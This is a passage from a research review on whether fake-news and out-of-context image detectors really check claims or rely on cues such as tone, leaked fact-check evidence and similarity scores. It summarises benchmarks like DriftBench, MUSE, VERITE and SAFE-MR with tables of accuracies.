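Wan and colleagues prompted Mistral and Llama 3 with a claim and asked whether it was true, without training them on the rewritten data. Neither model encountered the link that the test reversed, so the experiment measured only whether rewriting a text affects their verdicts. The two models' results barely changed in the table. Wan and colleagues infer that language models rely less on superficial correlations and can capture "deeper semantic signals", but the experiment doesn't support this.

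They also started at 53.9% and 58.8%. A coin would score 50% with every cue, and be more stable than either.

Accuracy was less stable on individual datasets than on average. Rewriting for sentiment raised Mistral's accuracy on Twitter16, a set of rumours, from 30.8% to 58.5%, but lowered it on AntiVax from 72.5% to 57.0%. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 54.6% on Twitter16 and fell from 74.0% to 50.2% on AntiVax. The wording clearly affected many verdicts, but the changes cancelled out in the average.

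A model that started at 90% and stayed there would be more interesting, and current models are far stronger than these two. But its stability would count as resistance to the misleading link only if the model had been exposed to that link, through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt. Even then, the stability would show only that the model doesn't use that cue, not that it checks claims.

### Rewriting the cue away

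Wan and colleagues propose using a language model to remove cues as well as add them. The model paraphrases each text, summarises its factual content or rewrites it in a neutral tone, both before training and before testing. They report relative improvements of up to 838%, for a detector whose accuracy rose from 6.8% to 63.9%.

For DeBERTa, the best version in each case gave these results:

| Reversed cue | Untreated | Best treatment | Accuracy after treatment |
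|---|---:|---|---:|
| Sentiment | 19.2% | summary | 45.4% |
| Tone | 6.7% | paraphrase | 52.5% |
| Word choice | 6.4% | paraphrase | 56.9% |
| Type of rewriting | 11.2% | summary | 36.2% |

These are large gains, but every figure is well below the original 80.2%. Two are below 50%, so the treatment probably left part of the cue in place. Combining treatments helped on AntiVax. When sentiment was reversed, neutral rewriting followed by a summary raised accuracy to 69.2%, compared with 58.0% for a summary alone.

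Even if rewriting removed every known cue, nothing in the training would make a detector check claims. Without tone, it would use topic if topic helped predict the label, or some other regularity that nobody has identified.

Two of the 16 datasets give an idea of how well a detector works when cues are scarce. Wan and colleagues built NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo from questions with known answers, turning correct answers into true statements and invented answers into false ones. A typical falsehood would be "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki". The tone and style of such statements reveal little, so a detector has to know the answer. DeBERTa scored 66.0% and 61.5% on the two datasets, which means it was mostly guessing.

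Cleaning can also damage the claim. In one of the study's examples, a passage says that the media are hiding something from the reader, then describes young men clearing up after a riot. The summary keeps the young men and the riot but drops the accusation against the media, which may be the part a fact-checker would want to investigate.

Some researchers build the correction into the detector. *Deconfounded Reasoning for Multimodal Fake News Detection via Causal Intervention* (2025) describes a system for video posts with three modules, each designed to remove the influence of one type of confounder. A confounder is a factor that creates a misleading correlation between the inputs and the label. The system improved accuracy on two video datasets. But it can correct only for the kinds of confounder its designers modelled, and higher accuracy on a dataset doesn't show that the detector has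 stopped relying on its cues. In the experiments with added cues, all three of Wan and colleagues' correlation-resistant detectors fell below 18% when the researchers reversed sentiment, tone or word choice.

Removing known cues is still worthwhile because it makes the easiest shortcut less useful. If a detector also receives evidence, training could then push it more strongly to use that evidence.

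### Varying the picture

*Drifting Away from Truth* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriftBench, which tests detectors on image-text pairs after changing how the content is expressed. DriftBench does not train detectors on a misleading link, so it isn't a full reversal experiment. The researchers took 2,000 true and 2,000 out-of-context pairs from NewsCLIPpings and used generative models to rephrase captions, produce variants of photographs and fabricate new stories, bringing the total to 16,000 items.

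The researchers tested three general vision-language models and three systems built for detecting misinformation (CMIE, SNIFFER and LEMMA). All six are well behind current models. The detectors also received evidence from the web, such as the titles of pages that carried the picture. The widely quoted average F1 loss of 14.8% matches the mean loss, in percentage points, across all six detectors and both true and false image-caption pairs when generated variants replaced the photographs. Rephrasing the captions usually had much less effect.

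An average conceals what happened. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were correct:

| Detector | True pairs, photograph | True pairs, generated picture | False pairs, photograph | False pairs, generated picture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 | 35.7 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.2 | 53.5 | 87.5 | 91.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 91.1 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 64.7 |
| CMIE | 93.6 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 72.1 |
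| SNIFFER | 93.2 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 71.1 |
| LEMMA | 92.8 | 83.1 | 66.5 | 54.7 |

The three general models called more pairs false when the pictures were generated, whether or not the pairs were false. They seem to treat a synthetic look as a cue for falsehood, and the table allows a makeshift reversal of that link. GPT-4o-mini averages 84.4% on true pairs with photographs and false pairs with generated pictures, where a synthetic look goes with falsehood. It averages 63.4% on true pairs with generated pictures and false pairs with photographs, where a synthetic look goes with truth. The gap is similar for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (19.8 points) and Qwen-VL-Plus (18.4 points), but only 6.1 points for SNIFFER and 2.4 for CMIE. LEMMA does one point better on the second combination.

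That gap need not come from the synthetic look itself. One true caption in DriftBench is about Prince Harry's return to Afghanistan, and the original photograph shows him in military clothing. GPT-4o-mini accepted that pair but rejected the generated version, because the picture showed a soldier with an Apache helicopter and the caption mentioned no helicopters. The reason is poor, but the verdict is defensible, since the generated picture isn't a photograph of Prince Harry and a fact-checker might well object to a post that presented it as one. Li and colleagues kept the label "real" because the variant was supposed to preserve the meaning. Their human judges agreed that it generally did, but a picture can show the same kind of scene without being a record of the event.

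Generating a new picture also changes the evidence, because a search is less likely to find pages that contain the new picture. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the search and not from the detector's response to the picture.

The researchers went further and planted evidence. They had GPT-4o write a statement supporting or refuting the caption and added it to the search results for the pairs with generated pictures. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Li and colleagues report these accuracies:

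| Detector | Before planting | After planting |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CMIE | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| SNIFFER | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| LEMMA | 68.9% | 41.9% |

Li and colleagues praise the stability of both LEMMA and CMIE, although LEMMA lost more than any other detector. In one of their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly rejects a picture of a horse with a caption about the racehorse Bobs Worth, but accepts the pair after the researchers add one invented title that restates the caption.

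These failures differ from DeBERTa's. Checking partly requires that the verdict change when the evidence changes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did respond to the new title, but it failed to assess whether the title was trustworthy. A small loss in performance such as SNIFFER's is equally ambiguous, since a detector that ignored the evidence altogether would lose nothing.

### Image cues that nobody has fully reversed

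No published experiment seems to have trained an image-text detector on data where an image cue accompanies one label, then tested it on data where the cue accompanies the other. *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022) ran a somewhat similar test. It redrew people in the pictures of fake Twitter posts in a cartoon style, and one detector's accuracy was 36.30%. If the test contained only fake posts, though, a score below 50% doesn't mean what it would on a balanced test. A detector trained on photographs might also fail on small cartoon faces for many reasons.

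The nearest modern equivalent breaks the link between cue and label but does not reverse it. Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, paired each of 4,406 news claims with its authentic photograph and with an AI-edited copy containing one detail that contradicts the claim, such as the wrong flag or uniform. The edited image is always the inconsistent one, so a detector could score perfectly by recognising the editing. Their own detector reached a macro-F1 of 94.88%. To test whether it depended on that cue, they built a control set with AI-generated images in both the consistent and inconsistent pairs, and concluded that the detector did not rely solely on whether an image looked synthetic.

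"Not solely" allows for some reliance, and another experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests there was some. The detector's performance dropped noticeably when a different image generator made the edits, following the same instructions and meant to create the same contradictions between claim and image. They suggest that training had partly adapted the detector to the look of the first generator's pictures.

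## Detectors that are given retrieved evidence

A detector that receives search results about a claim should have less need for cues such as the look of generated pictures. But it may still fail to check the claim against those results. One simple test is to hide the claim, as other experiments removed the text or the image.

### Verdicts on a hidden claim

Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, ran this test on text. They searched Google for each of 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, both fact-checking sites. The evidence was the snippets from the top ten results, excluding any from the site that had supplied the claim. Detectors had to predict the fact-checkers' rating, which on PolitiFact has six grades from "pants on fire!" to "true". The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the grades.

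| Dataset | Detector | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PolitiFact | Random forest on word counts | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| PolitiFact | LSTM network | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| PolitiFact | BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |
| Snopes | Random forest on word counts | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| Snopes | LSTM network | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| Snopes | BERT | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

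These scores are low, though random guessing on PolitiFact would give only about 0.17. Adding the claim to the evidence improved the score in only one row, by 0.005.

BERT's drop from 0.359 with evidence alone to 0.292 with both inputs looks odd, because a detector given both could ignore the claim. BERT evidently didn't learn to do so. When Hansen and colleagues removed the snippets one after another, the version with both inputs hardly got worse, so it was probably relying mostly on the claim. Its score is also close to the claim-only 0.282. Neither version of BERT seems to have compared the claim with the evidence.

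Hansen and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on these scores. The claims "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could bring up the same evidence. A detector that relies on evidence alone would then give both the same verdict, so it would be wrong about one of them.

Real search results depend on the claim. A query about a flat earth brings up different pages from a query about a round one, and a reader who sees ten snippets explaining why the earth isn't flat can tell both what somebody claimed and that it is false. A detector's success without the claim therefore doesn't show that the evidence is worthless, but it does raise the question of what in the snippets reveals the answer.

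In a follow-up also called *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) asked whether models are "fact-checking" or "gut-checking". They suspected that the models were relying on tone. Using BERT, they rewrote or filtered the texts to remove signals of style and emotion, then measured how adding the claim to the evidence changed macro F1. With unaltered texts, adding the claim lowered macro F1 by 0.003 on Snopes and 0.038 on PolitiFact. On Snopes, adding the claim raised it by 0.046 when they kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives, by 0.043 when they removed common function words, and by 0.028 when they paraphrased formal text informally. On PolitiFact, adding the claim produced no gain under any of the treatments.

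Kelk and colleagues treat a gain from adding the claim as a sign of reasoning, but the claim can also add cues of its own. Their best detector on Snopes, which scored 0.344, kept the emotional signals and gave BERT extra numbers for the intensity of eight emotions in the text. Adding the claim still raised its score by 0.038, which is hard to read as a move away from gut-checking. The filter that kept nouns, verbs and adjectives barely changed the evidence-only score, which was about 0.294 with the filter and 0.298 without it, so it can't have removed much of what made the evidence predictive.

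### Evidence that already contains the verdict

A simpler explanation for much of this is leaked evidence, which is retrieved material that already contains a fact-checker's verdict on the claim. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) found it in many of the snippets in MultiFC, the collection from which Hansen and colleagues took their claims.

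Excluding the site that checked a claim doesn't solve the problem, because other sites check the same claim or repeat the verdict. MultiFC includes the false claim that the country singer Merle Haggard left his estate to an LGBT group. A snippet from Pinterest attributed the story to "fake news reports".

Glockner and colleagues searched for telltale web addresses and phrases, and found leaks for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims. They then read the evidence for 100 claims where this search had found none, and 32 of those had leaks too. Allowing for a few false alarms, the true share is probably about 77%.

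They then trained BERT on the PolitiFact claims and scored it separately on test claims with and without detected leaks:

| Input | Accuracy with leaks (2,111 claims) | Accuracy without leaks (606 claims) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Snippets and their titles | 59.2% | 23.0% |
| The same, plus the claim | 59.3% | 25.9% |

Without leaks, BERT did little better than guessing among six grades. The claims with and without leaks differ in their mix of grades, but Glockner and colleagues confirmed the effect by giving BERT leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims. In that test, adding the claim no longer hurt BERT's performance, but it barely helped when the evidence was leaked.

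Leaks are so common partly because many false claims have no refutation other than a fact-check. For example, before fact-checkers investigated the claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks, no reliable source had reason to say that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it rested on the false premise that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

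Glockner and colleagues analysed how fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. In 20 cases, the fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49, they needed a "source guarantee", an assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, whatever the claim was based on. For example, people shared reports that a protest in Holland was against COVID-19 measures, when it was about gas extraction. An accurate report of a protest about gas extraction refutes the claim only if it concerns the same protest.

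A leaked verdict can still be good evidence. If an old falsehood is circulating again, an earlier fact-check may be the best result a search could find, and a detector that correctly matches it to the claim is legitimately checking that claim. But success on such claims doesn't predict success on new ones, which nobody has fact-checked.

Image-text collections also contain leaked evidence. In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise text from fact-checking articles and applied it to the evidence in several datasets, including MOCHEG and FACTIFY, which contain claims with textual and visual material.

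| Evidence | Estimated share from fact-checks |
|---|---:|
| MOCHEG | 83.6% |
| FACTIFY, refuted claims | 95.0% |
| FACTIFY, other claims | 6.4% |
| VERITE, true and miscaptioned pairs | 45.2% |
| VERITE, out-of-context pairs | 14.5% |
| NewsCLIPpings | 14.1% |

The classifier was right about only 79.5% of titles in its own test, so the figure for NewsCLIPpings may consist largely of false alarms. The figure also includes titles that contain no verdict, such as "Does This NASA Photo Show a 'Portal' and 'Wall' on Mars?" Chrysidis and colleagues didn't test how removing the leaks would change a detector's verdicts.

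The contrast within FACTIFY is the most worrying result, because a detector that recognised the prose of fact-checkers could identify nearly all the refuted claims. Its successor, Factify2, has the same flaw and others. *An In-Depth Survey on Multimodal Automatic Fact-Checking Datasets* (Gallegos Carvajal, Portelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that entrants in a contest on Factify2 identified refuted claims with up to 100% accuracy. Those claims average 109 characters, compared with 187 to 193 for the other classes. Their evidence is also shorter, averaging about 2,300 characters compared with at least 5,300. A detector could therefore identify many refuted claims by length alone. Almost none of them contain a web address, which is another cue a detector could use.

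### Building false pairs and searching crosswise

Leaks should matter less when software, not a liar, has made the false pairs, since no fact-checker has had a reason to write about them. This is the case for NewsCLIPpings, the main dataset for out-of-context detection. Luo and colleagues used four methods to choose a wrong photograph for a genuine news caption:

- the photograph that CLIP rates as most similar to the caption;
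- the photograph whose own caption is most similar to the given one;
- a photograph of a person named in the caption, in a different context;
- a photograph of the same kind of scene, for captions that name nobody.

For a caption about Angela Merkel and a parliament, the first three methods produced the governor of Tennessee addressing a general assembly, a speech by Ingeborg Berggreen-Merkel, and Angela Merkel at a summit. The two stories had to be at least 30 days apart to avoid accidental true matches. Their captions also could not share a named entity, such as a person or place, except when the method matched people.

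The false photographs still tended to match their captions less well than the originals. Luo and colleagues therefore discarded the worst matches until CLIP could pick the true photograph over the false one for a given caption only half the time. Each caption appears once in a true pair and once in a false one. People without access to a search engine judged 65.6% of a sample correctly. They accepted 96.2% of the true pairs but caught only 35.0% of the false ones.

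Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking*, added evidence to a balanced portion of the dataset, 85,360 pairs in all. They collected titles and captions from web pages found by a reverse search with the image, and used the caption to search for pictures. A detector can then compare the caption with the retrieved text and the image with the retrieved pictures, which is easier than comparing a text with a picture.

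One false pair joins a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant to a photograph of a wrecked highway in Chile. If both searches work, searching with the photograph finds text about Chile, which doesn't match the caption, and searching with the caption finds pictures of Fukushima, which don't match the photograph. With a true pair, both results should match.

Their detector, CCN, learns which evidence to give the most weight. It reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for CLIP without evidence. The evidence was also useful to people. Eight crowd workers who received it averaged 81.0% on 100 pairs, compared with 65.6% in the earlier study, although the pairs and the workers were different. In 28.3% of cases, the workers found only the evidence helpful, not the pair itself.

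Abdelnabi and colleagues foresaw that a detector could learn to classify pairs by whether the search had returned an exact match. A search for a true pair may return the article that the pair came from, whereas no article contains a false pair. For true pairs, they therefore deleted any evidence that matched the pair and came from the same website as the pair. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3%, and they concluded that the detector did not rely only on exact matches.

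That conclusion is fair, but the filter would not remove another website's copy of the photograph or the original caption with a word changed. A detector could still do well by looking for near matches.

### Six similarity scores

In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) tested how well a detector can do using similarity alone. Their method, MUSE, takes an image-caption pair and keeps only two search results, the picture most similar to the image and the text most similar to the caption. CLIP turns these four items into vectors. MUSE then calculates the cosine similarity between every two vectors and passes the six scores to a small, standard classifier.

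The classifier never receives the caption, the image or the evidence. It has no names, dates or places to compare. The table gives its accuracy on NewsCLIPpings when it has only one of the six similarities, and then with all of them:

| Similarity between | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Image and caption | 80.7% |
| Image and found picture | 79.9% |
| Caption and found text | 71.8% |
| Found picture and found text | 68.7% |
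| Caption and found picture | 55.5% |
| Image and found text | 54.0% |
| All six | 90.0% |

The two weakest comparisons are weak because each compares a search result with the query that found it. The found picture comes from searching with the caption, so comparing the two reveals very little about the image in the pair. Since every caption occurs in one true and one false pair, the result should be near 50%. Similarly, the found text comes from searching with the image, so comparing them reveals very little about the caption. Comparing the found picture with the found text reaches 68.7%, although it uses the original image and caption only to run the searches.

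Similarity between image and caption gives 80.7% with no evidence, even though Luo and colleagues had filtered their pairs to make CLIP useless. They filtered with a small version of CLIP, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues used a larger one, which evidently could still detect much of the difference between true and false pairs.

With all six numbers, MUSE matched or beat systems with far more machinery:

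| System | Main idea | Accuracy on NewsCLIPpings |
|---|---|---:|
| CCN | gives more weight to relevant evidence | 84.7% |
| SEN | estimates whether evidence supports or refutes the pair | 87.1% |
| ECENet | combines coarse and fine attention | 87.7% |
| SNIFFER | fine-tunes a vision-language model | 88.4% |
| RED-DOT | learns to predict which evidence is relevant | 90.3% |
| MUSE | six similarities | 90.0% |
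| AITR | adds the six similarities to an attention network | 93.3% |

The comparison somewhat favours MUSE. With the smaller CLIP that CCN and ECENet used, MUSE scored 85.4% and RED-DOT scored 87.8%, so more elaborate designs do help somewhat. But even AITR, also by Papadopoulos and colleagues, dropped to 89.4% without the six similarities.

MUSE also needs little training data. A version with a random forest as its classifier kept a high score with 1% of the training data, or about 710 pairs. Papadopoulos and colleagues infer that the patterns it relies on are very simple. A simple rule can still be a good one, such as rejecting a caption when the archive gives another date. The better test is whether MUSE still works when the caption is about the right subject but gets a crucial detail wrong.

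### Why miscaptioned images pass

VERITE, the set of test pairs that includes the Murmansk bridge, has such captions. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained MUSE on NewsCLIPpings and tested it on VERITE, its accuracy was 80.5% on true and out-of-context pairs but 51.2% on true and miscaptioned pairs. MUSE marked 12.4% of the 338 miscaptioned pairs as false, along with 10.1% of the 338 true pairs, so it could barely tell them apart. AITR did about as badly, detecting 13.0% of the miscaptioned pairs.

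The median similarities explain why:

| Pairs | Image and caption | Image and found picture | Caption and found text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NewsCLIPpings, true | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| NewsCLIPpings, out of context | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, true | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, out of context | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| VERITE, miscaptioned | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

In NewsCLIPpings, true pairs have higher values than false pairs in all three columns, so MUSE's classifier learns to treat high similarity as a sign of truth. A miscaptioned image usually shows the kind of thing its caption describes. Its first two values are almost the same as a true pair's, and its third is higher. The typical miscaptioned image therefore scores as slightly more likely to be true than the typical true pair under MUSE's learned rule.

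The third value is probably high because a search for a well-known miscaptioned photograph leads to pages about the false claim, including fact-checks. One article debunking the Kursk post is titled "2020 Photo Shared as Recent Bridge Collapse in Russia". Those words are close to the false caption, so the refutation would count as support under a similarity score. Chrysidis and colleagues estimate that 45.2% of the titles for true and miscaptioned pairs come from fact-checks, which fits this explanation, though the estimate doesn't separate the two classes. Leaked evidence raised BERT's scores on PolitiFact, but here it may have led to wrong verdicts.

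Better evidence wouldn't necessarily help. Let $t$ and $t'$ be the vectors of two captions that differ only in a date, and let $e$ be the vector of some retrieved text, all scaled to length 1. Then

$$|\,t \cdot e - t' \cdot e\,| \le \lVert t - t' \rVert$$

If CLIP gives the two captions nearly the same vector, both captions will be almost equally similar to any given text, even a dated newspaper report that confirms one and refutes the other. MUSE would have to distinguish the captions by something else, such as the pictures retrieved using each one.

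High similarity doesn't always go with truth, either. When Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues measured CLIP similarity between claims and their pictures in several datasets, true posts scored about five points higher than false ones on Fakeddit, but false items scored higher on CovID I and CovID II. There was little difference on FineFake and ReCOVery. A detector that had learned to associate a poor match with falsehood would tend to misjudge items in the CovID sets.

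### Finding the original publication

Some of what MUSE does is more than a shortcut. An earlier publication of the same photograph exposed the Kursk post. Similarly, when a reverse search with the photograph of the Chilean highway brings up reports about Chile, the caption about Fukushima matches them poorly because the photograph is from somewhere else. A verdict based on that mismatch depends on the evidence in the way that checking requires.

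Reverse image search has an advantage over text search because it can supply the source guarantee that Glockner and colleagues found fact-checkers often needed. Copies of a photograph all show the same event, whereas two written reports of a protest may describe different protests.

This defence works only if the search finds an earlier publication. A low similarity score may mean that the evidence contradicts the caption or that the search found nothing relevant, and MUSE can't distinguish the two. Tonglet and colleagues found that searches often miss earlier publications, and a genuine photograph first published an hour ago has no earlier publication to find. This weakness rarely shows up in tests on NewsCLIPpings, because its photographs come from four large news organisations whose pages are easy to find.

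The retrieved page must also be accurate. If a false caption has already spread, a search may return copies of it, which will closely match the claim. Glockner and colleagues read 100 false claims without detected leaks and found that 40 had evidence supporting them. In 35 of those cases, the evidence was itself misinformation. The planted titles in DriftBench exploited the same weakness.

Even when a detector is given the right page, it has to compare the disputed detail with what the page says. Similarity is often enough to detect out-of-context pairs, where the caption and photograph come from entirely different stories, but not to detect a wrong year.

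The results on VERITE suggest that the defence applies less well outside newspapers. The similarity between the caption and the retrieved text, which is the closest MUSE comes to comparing a claim with an image's history, scores 71.8% alone on NewsCLIPpings but only 52.2% on VERITE's true and out-of-context pairs. The image and caption alone give 70.9% on those VERITE pairs. Using all six similarities adds about ten points, so the evidence helps, but most of the score can be reached without it.

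*COVE* (2025) describes a system that works more like a fact-checker. It first predicts the image's original context, including who is in the picture, and then has the language model Llama 3 compare the caption with that context. A person can inspect the prediction and see which detail conflicts with the caption.

In an analysis of 200 examples from each of two datasets, incorrect details about the context caused 20.5% of this procedure's errors on NewsCLIPpings and 57.1% on 5Pils-OOC, which has many images from Africa and South Asia. The main source of these incorrect details on 5Pils-OOC was CLIP, which linked photographs to irrelevant Wikipedia entries. Those links caused a third of all the errors there and none on NewsCLIPpings, where most images have a Western context. Llama 3 seldom reasoned wrongly when it had the correct context. Establishing where a picture came from was harder,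 and a benchmark of Western news photographs understates that difficulty.

### Newer systems on the same tests

Ni (2026), in *SAFE-MR*, reran several detectors and added a new one. E2LVLM and TRUST-VL, both from 2025, are built on vision-language models.

| System | Accuracy on NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy on all of VERITE |
|---|---:|---:|
| MUSE | 86.8% | 67.5% |
| SNIFFER | 87.4% | 70.0% |
| AITR | 88.2% | 70.3% |
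| E2LVLM | 89.4% | 73.0% |
| TRUST-VL | 90.1% | 74.0% |
| SAFE-MR | 91.5% | 77.4% |

Ni divided NewsCLIPpings differently from Papadopoulos and colleagues, so the scores don't match the earlier ones. On VERITE, Ni merged out-of-context and miscaptioned pairs into a single "false" class, which makes up 66.2% of the pairs. A program that always answered "false" would therefore be nearly as accurate as MUSE.

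Merging the classes hides how often SAFE-MR rejected miscaptioned images, the result that matters most here, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. An accuracy of 77.4% with a macro F1 of 75.8% implies that SAFE-MR rejected about 78% of the false pairs and 23% of the true ones. Even if it rejected every out-of-context pair, it must have rejected at least about 57% of the miscaptioned images. That is a real improvement on the 2024 result for MUSE, which rejected miscaptioned and true pairs at almost the same rate. In Ni's rerun, MUSE rejected about 38% of the true pairs and may have rejected as few as 42% of the miscaptioned ones.

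SAFE-MR divides a post into separate claims and estimates whether each item of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. It treats copies of one report as a single source. It separately predicts whether the post is false and whether the evidence is sufficient to decide, and it can abstain if the evidence is not.

To train the second output, Ni deleted decisive evidence and penalised the system unless its sufficiency score fell. With $s(E)$ as the score for the full evidence and $s(E^-)$ as the score after the deletion, the penalty is

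$$\max\big(0,\; 0.2 - s(E) + s(E^-)\big)$$

It disappears once the score has dropped by at least 0.2. Training also included irrelevant additions, which were supposed to leave both outputs unchanged. Unlike in ordinary training, the loss therefore depends partly on how the detector responds to evidence.

Ni then altered the evidence for 600 posts and made each detector answer every time. These are some of the accuracies:

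| Evidence | AITR | E2LVLM | SAFE-MR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 77.4% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| Three quarters of key evidence deleted | 64.1% | 68.1% | 75.6% |
| None | 60.4% | 62.7% | 64.3% |
| Irrelevant items added | 72.6% | 77.5% | 82.8% |
| Credible items in conflict | 65.5% | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| Misleading items added | 66.4% | 72.4% | 78.2% |

All three detectors scored at least 17 points lower without evidence, so they were using it. Irrelevant additions should not have lowered the scores, but AITR lost 4.8 points and SAFE-MR lost 1.8. When SAFE-MR was not trained on altered evidence, its macro F1 on these tests fell from 78.5% to 73.4%, so that training seems to account for a good part of its advantage.

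The large losses after evidence is deleted don't show whether a detector uses a report's content or only its similarity to the caption. AITR, which relies heavily on similarity scores, also gets worse when its best match is removed. Changing only the date in the report could distinguish the two kinds of detector.

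## Vision-language models that give reasons for their verdicts

Unlike a detector built on similarity scores, a vision-language model can give reasons for its verdict. It can write, for example, that a post about May 2022 is false because its photograph appeared in an article from June 2020. Reading this argument doesn't show whether the model used it to reach the verdict. The model might have answered "false" because of the exclamation in the caption, and written the argument because such arguments usually accompany that answer. To find out, researchers have to change the picture, the text or the argument itself and record whether the verdict changes.

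### Pictures that change a verdict without adding evidence

*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) asked four models to label each of 2,442 test claims from MOCHEG as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. MOCHEG collects written claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, along with the passages and pictures that fact-checkers used. The models always received the fact-checkers' text evidence, with either no picture, the fact-checkers' picture, or a picture that a version of CLIP had retrieved for the claim.

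| Model | Text only | Text and fact-checkers' picture | Text and retrieved picture | Best input for each claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.627 | 0.620 | 0.596 | 0.692 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 0.509 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.547 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision (2024) | 0.496 | 0.462 | 0.412 | 0.590 |

The figures are accuracies. The last column counts a claim as correct if any of the inputs led to the right verdict.

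All four models did best without a picture. This is unsurprising for many claims, where a model is right to ignore the picture. For example, no photograph could settle the study's example claim that a farm with 2,500 dairy cattle produces as much waste as a city of 411,000 people. The text evidence may also already contain the answer, since most of MOCHEG's evidence seems to come from fact-checks.

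A model that ignores useless pictures should keep its verdict when one is added, but GPT-4o didn't always do so. On a separate set of 1,490 claims, adding a picture turned 51 wrong verdicts into right ones and 61 right verdicts into wrong ones. Two annotators labelled the pictures in these 112 cases as necessary if they supplied unique information that the verdict required, and unnecessary if they repeated the text or were irrelevant, such as a plain portrait of somebody in the story. The annotators agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81) and classed 32 pictures as necessary and 80 as unnecessary.

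The accompanying picture is needed to check the claim that Mayor Quimby, in an episode of *The Simpsons*, cancels a trip to the Bahamas while he is in the Bahamas. The text evidence is about the real mayor of Austin, Texas, who travelled to Mexico during the COVID-19 pandemic, so only the still from the cartoon bears on the claim. If a model gets the verdict wrong despite being given the still, it is using the picture badly.

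Of the 112 changed verdicts, 80 (71%) followed the addition of a picture that held nothing the model needed. Only 32 changes involved a necessary picture, so at least 19 of the 51 corrected verdicts must have come with an unnecessary one. An accuracy score would count those corrections as successful uses of visual evidence.

The study did find a significant association between necessary pictures and corrected verdicts, so GPT-4o was getting some useful information from them. The annotators looked only at cases where the picture had made a difference, so 71% isn't an estimate of how often pictures are useless in MOCHEG as a whole.

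The last column of the table probably overstates what better use of pictures could achieve, because a model gets credit for a claim if any of its three attempts is correct. A model whose verdicts shift with irrelevant changes to the input would also score higher under this rule. A fair comparison would run the same text with several blank or unrelated pictures, score the results the same way, and attribute only the gain beyond that score to what the pictures show.

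### When the text overrides the picture

In fake-news detection, the caption is the claim being checked. If it influences how a model describes the picture, the model will tend to confirm the caption whether or not it is true.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured how far a sentence can override an image. The study used 499 AI-generated pictures of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, and 499 ordinary photographs. Each picture came with a question and a true, false or irrelevant sentence, both written by Gemini 3 Flash. For the odd pictures, the false sentence described the scene people would expect.

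Lai and Huang ran six models in April and May 2026. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers on the odd pictures. In every column after the first, the models were also given the false sentence.

| Model | Picture only | Picture and false text | Step-by-step reasoning | Description first, text visible | Description first, text hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 48.1 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
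| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 65.1 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 39.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 55.1 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 55.5 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

In the last two columns, the model first describes the picture. In a second call, it answers from the description and the false sentence, without the picture. The two columns differ in whether the model was also given the sentence when it described the picture.

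GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% even though it was prompted to prioritise the picture in a conflict. Its answers followed the false sentence in 92.0% of cases.

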